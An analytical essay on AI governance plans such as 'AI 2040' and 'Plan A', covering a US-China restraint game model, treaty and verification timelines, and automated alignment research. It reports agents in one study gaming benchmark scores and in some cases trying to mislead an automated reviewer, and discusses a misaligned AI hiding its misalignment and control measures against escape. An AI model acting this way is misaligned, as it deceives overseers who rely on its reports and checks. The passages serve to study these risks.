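A small model from game theory shows what these arrangements are for. Two countries each decide whether to restrain their AI development or to race, without knowing what the other will do. A country's payoff is R if both restrain, P if both race, T if it races alone and S if it restrains alone. Suppose R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. Restraining alone is then the worst outcome, because the country falls behind. Restraint by both is the best, because even the winner of a race might lose control of its AI.

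Let q be the probability that the other country restrains. Restraint gives an average payoff of qR + (1 − q)S, and racing gives qT + (1 − q)P. Restraint is at least as good as racing when

qR + (1 − q)S ≥ qT + (1 − q)P.

If R is greater than T and P is greater than S, this rearranges to

q ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With these numbers, q must be at least 2/3. A government that sees a 60 per cent chance of restraint by its rival does better by racing, even though both countries would prefer that neither raced. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Neither country has a reason to change course if both are restrained or if both are racing, and the payoffs don't determine which outcome occurs.

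If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then better whatever the other country does, so no value of q is high enough to make cooperation the better choice. Inspection can change this if the penalty and the chance of detection are large enough to bring the average payoff from racing alone below R. If inspectors catch a lone racer with probability d, and the penalty lowers its payoff by L, that average is T − dL.

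| What changes | R | T | P | S | Lowest q at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Racing alone pays more | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | none |
| Same, with a penalty of 4 and a 50% chance of detection | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Same, with a penalty of 4 and a 30% chance of detection | 4 | 3.8 | 2 | 0 | 91% |
| Starting case, but leaders fear a two-sided race more | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
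| Starting case, but restraining alone costs less | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Starting case, but the deal costs one side its lead | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 100% |

These payoffs are invented, and the model allows only a single simultaneous choice, while real governments can bargain, watch each other and change their minds. Still, in the model's terms, a planner who lists "both leaders agree" as a step sets q at 1 and assumes that R exceeds T.

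Plan A is better than that, because it argues for R over T. Fear of disruption and of losing control lowers the value of racing, whether one state races or both do, and audits and compute destruction supply d and L. But Plan A assumes American restraint, so its China faces a partner that is certain to keep its word. A real Chinese leader would have to estimate q from how the United States behaves. Assuming a wise American government therefore gives the plan good policy at home and also makes the deal safe for Beijing to sign.

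### Bargains, false alarms and going first

So far both countries have had the same payoffs, but Friedman's main objection is that they would differ in practice. Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time for its firms to catch up. He thinks these concessions are the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington, while a deal that protected America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. The last row of the table shows that if losing its lead lowers America's R from 4 to 3, the United States should restrain only if it is certain that China will. Better inspections don't raise R, so they can't solve the problem alone, but they can help by making cheating less attractive.

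The threat to destroy data centres creates risks for honest governments too. The blogger points out that nuclear deterrence relies on radar stations that can detect a launch, whereas the warning of an AI breakout would be a judgement by experts who often disagree. A government might also set off the destruction for an unrelated reason, such as its own economy depending less on AI chips than its rival's. Friedman adds that valuable sites in exposed places could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm, and that the authors treat Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although they are sovereign states with interests of their own.

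Suppose that in a world where both countries restrain, a false alarm brings the same penalty L with probability f. Mutual restraint is then worth R − fL, and it beats racing alone only if

(d − f)L > T − R.

With T at 5, R at 4 and a penalty of 4, the chance of catching a cheat has to exceed the chance of a false alarm by more than 25 percentage points to deter cheating. A heavier penalty helps only if inspectors can tell cheats from compliant states. Otherwise it makes signing more dangerous for everyone.

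The blogger also complains that the authors describe how to destroy computing power but give the two governments no procedure for settling disputes before it comes to that. In the scenario, when a Chinese firm makes a breakthrough that American regulators consider dangerous, the president telephones Xi, and the two yell at each other and bargain until Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. The author who replied said the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thought that openness about research plus the threat of destroying computing power would still improve on the present. That may be true once a deal exists, but the blogger's point was that governments would hesitate to sign one without knowing the rules.

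Since July, the authors have moved toward an approach that relies less on assumed cooperation. Hamamoto reports that in August they wrote that it may be better to start with domestic regulation and extend it to other countries later. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo now also thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too.

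If America restrained itself first, Beijing could see that restraint before deciding. The case for going first also depends on S, the payoff for restraining alone. If S were as high as the payoff when neither country restrains itself (P), and mutual restraint (R) were still better than letting the other country restrain itself alone (T), America would lose nothing by going first, whatever China did. Much therefore depends on how far Chinese companies could keep advancing without new American models and methods to learn from. That question is hard, but researchers can study it now, whereas they cannot yet study the intentions of leaders in 2029.

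### Historical comparisons

In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo supports the idea of a deal by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. He says that in nuclear non-proliferation, the leading power restrained itself to get an agreement. He adds that AI is much more dangerous to its owner than nuclear weapons are, because a country's own AI might turn on it, and that a president could use superintelligence, unlike a nuclear arsenal, to become a dictator.

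The danger to the owner lowers T for everybody, which supports his case. The danger of dictatorship lowers T for citizens, but perhaps not for the president, who would hold the power and who also negotiates. The model hides this conflict between president and citizens because it treats a country as one player with one set of payoffs.

His other comparison is the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two had been close to enemies, yet their staffs coordinated constantly, even while Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. He expects Plan A to look more like that than like one big treaty. The alliance shows that governments can cooperate closely without trust. But by then Germany had attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, so neither government needed a forecast to see the danger, and the cooperation ended soon after the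 victory. The arms control agreements that Alexander mentions lasted longer. START and New START limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before Russia suspended New START in 2023. New START expired in 2026.

### The dialogue of 2026

The United States and China began to talk about AI in 2026, though about something much smaller than a slowdown. A few days before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi in late September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during consultations on trade. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that after the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

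According to the White House, both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", and the dialogue would cover its risks and benefits. China Daily had written only of "AI related issues" in its headline about the earlier talks. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement, noted that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

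Experts who spoke to VOA expected a system for reporting incidents, not joint governance of AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. McGuire thought the summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share America's technological lead, but companies in Plan A give up that lead when they publish their research.

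It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described the dialogue as established. He said the two countries were setting up the warning channel and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In the remarks Sputnik reported, he did not mention any meeting already held under the new arrangement.

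None of this refutes Plan A, which places the deal in 2029 and describes it as unlikely. It is also weak evidence in the plan's favour, because governments have different incentives when sharing warnings than when slowing down. A government that reports a runaway AI agent gives up a little secrecy and gains a warning in return later, so it has little reason to stay silent. A government that stops training its best models, however, could lose the race. Cooperation on warnings can build habits and contacts that help with a slowdown, as McGuire suggested when he called the dialogue a possible confidence-building measure, but it is only weak evidence about q. In the invented plan for a verified limit by 2030, the first step is for both leaders to decide to negotiate. By mid-November 2026 they had agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, but neither government had publicly offered in these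 talks to limit its own AI.

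## How do plans underestimate the time that laws, treaties and inspections take?

In November 2026 the United States and China were still setting up talks about AI. Suppose that in December, officials in both capitals begin the first step of the invented plan, getting their leaders to decide to negotiate. The plan's author wants a verified limit on the largest training runs in force by the end of 2030, which leaves 48 months. Someone planning forward would have to find out how long similar work has taken and add up the times. Because the end date is already fixed, the author can skip that and divide the 48 months among the steps.

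### Making the schedule fit

All the durations in this example are illustrative. The leaders take 6 months to decide. Negotiators then need 18 months to agree on a text. Engineers start at the same time and need 24 months to build and test the verification equipment. Once the equipment works, both states take 12 months to pass their laws, and the inspectors then need another 12 to take up their posts. The talks end before the equipment is ready, so they don't add to the total of 6 + 24 + 12 + 12 = 54 months. The limit comes into force in June 2031, six months late.

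The author now cuts every duration by a third, to 4, 12, 16, 8 and 8 months. The plan then takes 36 months, and the limit arrives in December 2029, a year early, although nothing in the world has changed. Cutting each step by a ninth would have been just enough to meet the December 2030 deadline. The talks would take 16 months instead of 18, and a reader who accepted 18 is unlikely to object to 16.

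The author can also keep the durations and change the order. The table shows how a few such changes affect a plan that starts in December 2026.

| Version of the schedule | Months | Limit in force |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 54 | June 2031 |
| Every step cut by a third | 36 | December 2029 |
| Inspectors take up their posts while lawmakers are still passing the laws | 42 | June 2030 |
| Lawmakers start as soon as negotiators finish the text | 48 | December 2030 |
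| Engineers wait for the finished text before they start | 72 | December 2032 |
| First estimate, but the equipment fails its test and needs another year | 66 | June 2032 |

Sending in inspectors early takes a year off the plan, but nobody has to admit them until the laws pass. Starting the laws early is more reasonable, but lawmakers would have to vote for a limit before anyone has shown that inspectors can check it, and the schedule would have no slack. The 72-month version may be more realistic than it looks, because engineers need to know what the negotiators want them to detect. For example, a device that shows a data centre is only serving customers differs from one that measures the size of a training run.

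Steps that run side by side also take longer than a chart suggests, because the next step has to wait for the slower of the two. Suppose the talks are equally likely to take 6 or 30 months, and the equipment is equally likely to take 18 or 30. The averages are still 18 and 24. Both finish within 18 months only one time in four, and otherwise the next step waits 30 months. The average wait is therefore 27 months, although the author's chart shows 24.

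Bad timing can delay a plan even if nobody is slow. On the first estimate, negotiators finish the text in December 2028, a month after an American presidential election, and the next president has to get the law through Congress. Delays like this are easy to miss because they involve hardly any work. The students who estimated their working hours well but their finishing dates badly missed similar delays.

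### Equipment that engineers still have to build

The AI Futures Project added a crash programme to *AI 2040* and based its deadline on the progress of AI. The group wanted the United States and China to pause before either had an AI that could write software better than the best human programmers, so the work on verification had to start earlier in the story.

Even with that head start, 2029 is crowded. In Hamamoto's summary, the deal, the declarations, the first inspections and the pause in training all happen that year, and both sides also begin fitting devices that check that training has stopped. The first checks are deliberately simple. Declarations begin with companies that have bought computing power equal to more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $100 million, and smaller owners follow within a year. In a summary for policymakers that the group added in September, governments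 pause training while engineers are still developing better verification. This is a sensible way to save time, because the pause no longer has to wait for the finished equipment, but both governments have to trust rough checks during the months when they know least about each other.

It is uncertain how soon the better equipment could be ready. In July 2026 Scott Alexander wrote at Astral Codex Ten that it would take one to two years. He had recently recommended grants to organisations working on it, so he probably knows the field but also has a reason to think well of it. A report from Oxford, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), estimated that AI work in data centres could be checked "within a few years if serious efforts are made". One scheme it describes needs special hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, that can run checks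 without exposing private data. Money is probably not the main obstacle. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo argues that the first hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

Some of the technology that inspections would need already exists. A speaker in the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains that a chip can already prove to outsiders that it is a genuine Nvidia product with the latest security updates. Some chips can also run a program in a sealed area and show outsiders which program it is. These proofs help a customer who trusts Nvidia, but a Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust it. The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore doesn't require the two sides to trust the same chips. Devices called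 network taps record the traffic between machines, and computers with no outside connection check the records. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, are an alternative, but the design includes them only "if and when" the technique matures.

Work on these parts is at an early stage. Amodo Design, a hardware firm building prototypes for *AI 2040*'s approach, has graded the 17 strands of engineering that the approach needs. *Fides*, an open-source project that tests part of the approach in software, lists the grades as four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. These add up to 18, so one strand was probably counted twice, but fewer than a quarter were active either way. The uncertain strand is memory wiping, which would regularly erase a machine's memory so that nobody could use it for secret training. In an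 early test, Amodo apparently needed about 24 hours to wipe one rack of machines and left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

*All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an undated blog post by nacicankaya, who works on the devices, is more encouraging. It reports that the builders had mostly agreed on the simplest version worth making and were finishing papers on its design. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that government and industry set up a consortium to prototype the technology, test it on real hardware and build a fully verifiable data centre.

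Alexander's estimate of one to two years may be right for building a working device, counting from when well-funded teams are working on every strand. By Amodo's grades, that had not happened yet. The rival's security service also has to accept the device. Each government will want its own experts to take the equipment apart and try to fool it, and then the two sides have to agree on what the experts found. The invented plan allows 24 months for all of this.

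### How long similar work has taken

When an interviewer asked Kokotajlo why companies couldn't solve alignment in a few months, he replied by asking when in history anyone had done such a thing so quickly. "Most things take more than three months," he said. It's a fair argument, and it applies equally to treaties and laws.

The invented plan allows 18 months for talks and 12 months for laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons and sends inspectors to check, took much longer. Diplomats in Geneva set up a working group in 1980 and finished the text in 1992. States began signing in January 1993, but too few had ratified the treaty for it to take effect until April 1997, 51 months later. Inspectors began work within weeks because a preparatory commission in The Hague had trained them during the wait. Members had ten years to destroy their declared stockpiles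 and could get an extension to 2012, but the United States didn't finish until 2023.

The Convention needed 65 ratifications, but a deal between two governments would need only two, so twelve years of talks is probably too pessimistic an estimate for such a deal. Governments can move quickly, as they did on the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Formal talks began in December 1986, states signed it in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989, about 25 months after the talks began.

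Those 25 months came after more than a decade of earlier work. Chemists published a warning about these chemicals in 1974, the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used them in 1978, and governments spent the first half of the 1980s negotiating a general convention on the ozone layer. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes seemed likely to be available soon. The negotiators also left out the slowest parts of the invented plan. Governments report their own production and trade, and no foreign inspectors visit the factories. Someone who cites Montreal to defend a short schedule for an AI treaty should also count the years before 1986, and then add time for equipment and inspectors.

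Lawmakers set a deadline in the European Union's AI Act and later postponed it. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Companies had until August 2026 to meet its duties for most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. On 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline, an amending law took effect. It moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for stand-alone systems, whose makers now have 40 months from the Act's entry into force instead of 24. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and several member states had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. This supporting work held up the duties even though the EU had already passed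 the law and had no rival to negotiate with. Companies had also lobbied for more time, so part of the delay was a choice.

These cases don't give us an average, and a sceptic could easily have picked three slower ones. They are still better evidence of how long the work takes than the 48 months that happen to remain before a deadline. In each case, the signing or vote that the public remembers took only a small part of the time.

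### The deal also has to last

The goal "in force by the end of 2030" doesn't specify how long the limit has to stay in force. *AI 2040* needs its deal to hold from 2029 to 2040. It estimates a 48 per cent chance that the deal will collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, which is about 6 per cent a year if the risk is the same every year.

Alexander's precedents include New START and the Iran nuclear deal. New START was in force for fifteen years, from February 2011 to February 2026, but its on-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The Iran deal took about 20 months to negotiate after an interim agreement in 2013. The parties began carrying it out in January 2016, and the United States left about 28 months later, in May 2018. The limit in the invented plan would hold until the end of 2045 if it lasted as long as New START, but only until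 April 2033 if it lasted as long as American participation in the Iran deal.

New START is the more favourable precedent. Its negotiators finished the text in about a year, but they could build on the inspections of the earlier START treaty, and AI has no earlier treaty of that kind.

The deal's length matters a lot if governments use it to buy time for research. Alexander thinks the two governments have to achieve what they want within a decade or two, and he expects the deal to fall apart if they drift. He reports an estimate that a cheat with 1.5 per cent of its chips hidden would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a late collapse could be worse than an early one. In the scenario, companies keep building data centres while the deal holds back their software. Total computing power grows about 100-fold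 by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, anyone who restarted the race would have up to 10,000 times as much computing power as at the beginning. The plan to destroy the new data centres would prevent this only if it still worked when the deal failed.

### Can a crisis speed things up?

Defenders of short schedules answer that past timelines are a poor guide because emergencies change what institutions can do. IFP gives the best-known example in its argument for building data centres faster. Since 2000, new drugs have taken an average of ten years to develop, but the first Covid vaccine took nine months with the help of Operation Warp Speed.

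The Covid vaccines do show that money and urgency can shorten a technical step. The American government paid for several vaccines at once and had companies make doses before the trials had finished. Some of those vaccines came late or failed, which did little harm because others worked. A crash programme for verification could also allow for failure by backing several designs at once, though this is expensive. But researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years before 2020, and regulators already knew how to judge a vaccine trial. Unlike vaccine developers, inspectors would also face an opponent, because a government with a covert project would study their equipment in order to cheat it.

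Crises can also speed up political decisions. Scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. Kokotajlo makes the same point with a comparison to the wartime alliance between Washington and Moscow. If an AI disaster frightened both leaders, they might finish step 1 in a week instead of 6 months, but that would cut only about a ninth of the plan's 54 months. A crisis could also shorten the time available. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, when the negotiators in the invented plan would be finishing their text.

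Alexander recalls the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises, and that the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready. On that view, people should do the slow work before the crisis. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret having almost nothing important happen in *AI 2040* until the deal with China. He saw reason to start with regulation at home, because it might be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely.

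Suppose that, in the invented plan, both countries had already given inspectors the legal right to enter data centres, and engineers had finished testing the equipment, before the leaders decided to negotiate. Only the decision, the text and the inspectors' arrival would remain, and these take 6 + 18 + 12 = 36 months. The plan's author reached the same total by cutting every duration by a third, but here engineers and lawmakers would have done three years' worth of work beforehand.

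## Which steps have no known way of being carried out?

Extra time helps only with work that somebody knows how to do. Engineers can start building a network tap years before any summit, and lawyers can draft a bill. If nobody knows how to carry out a step, starting early may achieve nothing, and the planner's estimate of how many months it will take is a guess about when someone will make a discovery.

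The name "miracle step" comes from a Sidney Harris cartoon, which UC San Diego's *Cartoon Gallery* displays. Two scientists look at a blackboard on which the second step reads "then a miracle occurs", and one says, "I think you should be more explicit here in step two." Smith reported in *Humor in science enjoyed*, an undated newspaper column, that publishers had reprinted the cartoon about 100 times and that it had appeared on T-shirts and in textbooks. Harris told her that he knew no science and copied his blackboard formulas from an encyclopedia, changing them a little. The formulas only have to look right for the joke to work, but in a long policy plan the steps around the miracle may actually be right, which makes the gap easier to miss.

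### Five tests

Five questions help to find miracle steps, the ones with no actor, mechanism or evidence behind them, and to judge how much damage they do:

1. Actor: who would do this, and would they take the job?
2. Mechanism: what would they do, and why would that produce the result?
3. Smaller instance: has anyone done the same kind of thing on a smaller scale?
4. Cost: how much money, labour and time would it take, at least to within a factor of ten?
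5. Fallback: what happens to the rest of the plan if this fails?

A working smaller version of a step is the hardest evidence to fake, but it has to include whatever makes the full step difficult. Inspectors who can count the chips in one cooperative data centre have shown little about whether they could find chips in a hidden one. Asking what a step would cost helps expose vague plans, because someone who can't give a rough estimate usually doesn't know what work the step involves.

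An unsolved step isn't always a miracle step. When President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit to a moon landing, the United States had about 15 minutes' experience of human spaceflight, and nobody had ever docked two spacecraft. But he gave the job to NASA, which wanted it, and he estimated the extra cost at seven to nine billion dollars over five years. NASA then ran a separate programme, Gemini, partly to practise docking, and first docked two spacecraft in 1966. If docking had proved impossible, engineers had other, more expensive ways to reach the moon.

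An open research problem differs from a miracle step partly because the planner admits that it is unsolved and plans accordingly. A planner who writes "alignment is an open problem" and then schedules the next step for the following January has treated the problem as solved.

### Having AI solve alignment

Many technical plans for superintelligence leave the hardest problem to AI itself. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, the reasoning is that since nobody knows how to align superintelligence, people should build AI slightly better than humans at research and have it work out how.

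OpenAI made this a formal plan in July 2023. Its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and solve the core technical problems by July 2027. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured when it announced the plan, and acknowledged that success was not guaranteed.

That plan did better on the five tests than most. It had named leaders, an outline of a method and a budget. In December 2023 the team also published a small instance, in which a weak model supervised the training of a stronger one and the stronger one recovered part of its full ability. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never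 received the promised computing power. These events don't show that the research was impossible, but they do show that a plan with a named actor and a public budget can lose that actor well before its deadline.

*AI 2040* depends even more on the same step. *A short summary of AI 2040*, a post by a sympathetic reader, calls solving alignment the "sole win condition". According to 80,000 Hours, the work has four stages. First, independently trained AIs monitor one another while hostile testers attack the defences. Second, researchers use better data, redesigned training and interpretability (methods for reading what happens inside a model) to make AIs that match top human experts and are honest, though perhaps not in every situation. Third, vast numbers of these AIs do alignment research. Finally, they develop systems that people can understand thoroughly or prove safe.

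Scott Alexander, writing at Astral Codex Ten, sees a "bootstraps problem" in this plan, because people need trustworthy AIs to do the research that would make AIs trustworthy. The plan therefore begins with control. The data centres have connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, guards search visitors for USB drives, and AIs from rival companies and countries watch everything the researchers do. Experimenters also deliberately create misaligned models to see what they can do. People get what useful work they can from AIs they only partly trust, use it to make the next ones more trustworthy, and only then spend tens of billions of researcher-years on the main problem.

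Guards and slow cables are a real mechanism for stopping an AI from leaving the building, but people can't use them to check whether the theory of alignment it hands over is correct. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that an AI that noticed its own misalignment might hide it until hiding was no longer necessary, so people's tests would give no warning. He thinks a decade of purely human research probably wouldn't be enough, but he finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion aligned AIs thinking at 100 times human speed. One of the scenario's authors, replying to a critic for the AI Futures Project, granted that making AIs philosophically competent may be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The author wrote that with years of access to human-level AIs, people "will (hopefully) make progress on this".

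*AI 2040* has a fallback, which many plans lack. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause continues. But the pause lasts only as long as the deal, and *AI 2040* puts the risk that the deal collapses or is seriously impaired in its first ten years at 48 per cent. If the risk were the same over the next ten, the chance that the deal was still sound after twenty years would be 0.52 × 0.52, or about 27 per cent. So if the research takes twice as long as hoped, the deal would probably have collapsed or been seriously impaired by the time the fallback was needed.

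### What AI researchers managed in 2026

An earlier Anthropic study took up the Superalignment team's old question of how to train a strong model using only a weaker one as teacher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers, working for seven days, recovered 23 per cent of the gap between the weak teacher and the strong model's full ability. Copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, then recovered 97 per cent in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, who was by then at Anthropic, concluded that automating "this kind of research is already practical". But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results vanished in production.

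In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, went further. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, among them deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with something harmful). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and got back a score. On each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

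(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if any one benchmark did not improve. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

The comparison with humans is weaker than it sounds. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours, and none could revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, but their result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck alone would raise it. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison. They see it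 as a reason for humans to choose the benchmarks and agents to search for methods.

On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods followed one approach that was already in the literature. When Chen and colleagues optimised against only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. The agents seem to be good at searching among known approaches when people have already explored them well.

One experiment came closer to the step that the big plans need, where a model aligns its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable. On an automated audit of the ten failures, its best attempt scored 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But the agent was optimising against the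 same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the two models were nearly equal in capability, so the result is little evidence of how well a model could align a far more capable successor.

Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent re-ran an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, while in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

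Everything above concerns failures that people can already measure. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argued earlier in 2026 that automated researchers are dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgment lets their errors through. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes first automating the research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, then using a great deal of it to make it safe to automate the rest, which the essay calls conceptual alignment research. The author thinks there is "a real shot" at this. The plan requires that people can evaluate the conceptual work, that the AIs either don't scheme or do good work anyway, and that someone provides enough time and money. The essay calls it plausible that any of these conditions could fail.

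The evidence on open-ended research is less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, which is close to alignment work. The other was how to detect when a model meets data unlike its training data. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

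The agents did nearly all the engineering unaided. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and needed human help with only one software bug. Of eleven AI researchers and policy specialists asked beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. But the agents lacked judgment. One set aside 42 hours for exploring ideas and settled on a method after five. They dropped ambitious hypotheses after small tests and left more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers rejected their drafts, they added caveats and carried on with the same approach. One human reviewer called the jump from a few failed signals to a general negative conclusion "a huge leap".

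Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew they were reading an AI's work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Repeating one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced much the same failures, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain them, though later models may do better.

OpenAI said in its September 2026 post *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after Superalignment was supposed to have solved the problem. The target is evidence that a rich company intends to build the workforce, but not that the workforce will be good at alignment. The same system could also speed up the capabilities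 that alignment has to keep pace with.

| What the AI researchers have to do | Evidence by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Write the code and run the experiments | Strong, from Chen and colleagues and from Kirgis and colleagues |
| Reduce a known failure that a benchmark measures | Good on small models, with one early test on a large one |
| Choose a question and judge when the evidence settles it | Agents failed on both of Kirgis and colleagues' papers |
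| Do honest work when nobody can check the answer | No direct test, and a few agents cheated even where a score decided |
| Show that a far more capable system than any before it is safe | None |

"AI solves alignment" therefore combines several steps. The upper rows now pass the test of a smaller instance, and at a known price, since Chen and colleagues put an agent's running cost at about $4 an hour. The lower rows have proposed mechanisms but no instance at any scale. Plans like *AI 2040*, which states how uncertain it is, openly label those rows as research problems. The lower rows become miracle steps when someone cites results for the upper rows as proof that all the steps are under way.

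### Proving that an AI is safe

Other researchers would rather not depend on an AI's good intentions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines, also in mathematics, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the modelled world, or that its probability of failing to is no higher than some small limit. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, backed the idea in 2024 with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed. The programme's plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that checks an AI agent's proposed actions in a particular setting,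 such as running an electricity network, before the agent carries them out.

Formal proof has a clearer mechanism than any plan to have AI do the research, and it has worked on smaller systems. In 2009 a team in Australia published a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The code was about 8,700 lines long, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. Computer scientists have also proved properties of small neural networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. Those networks have about 300 artificial neurons each, a tiny fraction of the number in a modern language model.

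The main objection is that the world model and the specification carry the difficulty. Andrew Dickson argued along these lines in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*: a proof is about symbols, and nobody can describe bodies or societies in symbols accurately enough to prove what a powerful AI will do to them. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let e be the proven limit on the chance that the AI breaks the specification in the modelled world, m the chance that the real world does something the model rules out, and s the chance of a harm that the specification fails to forbid. Then

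chance of harm ≤ e + m + s.

Suppose the verifier reduces e to one in a million, while m and s are 5 per cent each. The guaranteed limit on the chance of harm is then about 10 per cent, and improving the proof further barely lowers it. The seL4 proof assumed that the hardware behaves as specified, but in 2018 researchers showed that many processors leak secrets through side effects that such specifications left out.

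Proponents reply that a world model need not be precise or complete. It can allow for everything that might happen instead of predicting what will, and it can cover a single setting with known physics. AI can help write it, and human experts can criticise it because its assumptions are written down. While the system runs, a monitor can compare events with the model and switch to a simple safe controller when they diverge, which also provides a fallback that doesn't require a treaty.

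This reply is convincing for a power network, where engineers know the physics and can list the possible disasters. It is much weaker for an AI that advises ministers or does open-ended science, because nobody can list all the possible harms, and a safe controller may not help once people have acted on bad advice. The programme had a budget and someone to carry it out, but nobody has estimated the cost of extending the method to general-purpose AI.

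Each of the two agendas also relies partly on the other. In the best case that Alexander describes for *AI 2040*, the AI researchers replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind that people can prove things about. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help write the world models. Using AI to write the proofs isn't circular, because a small, simple program can check a proof even if an untrusted AI wrote it. No such program can check whether a world model matches the world or whether a specification captures what people care about, so relying on AI for those parts depends on the steps in the table's unsupported rows.

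### "Political will emerges"

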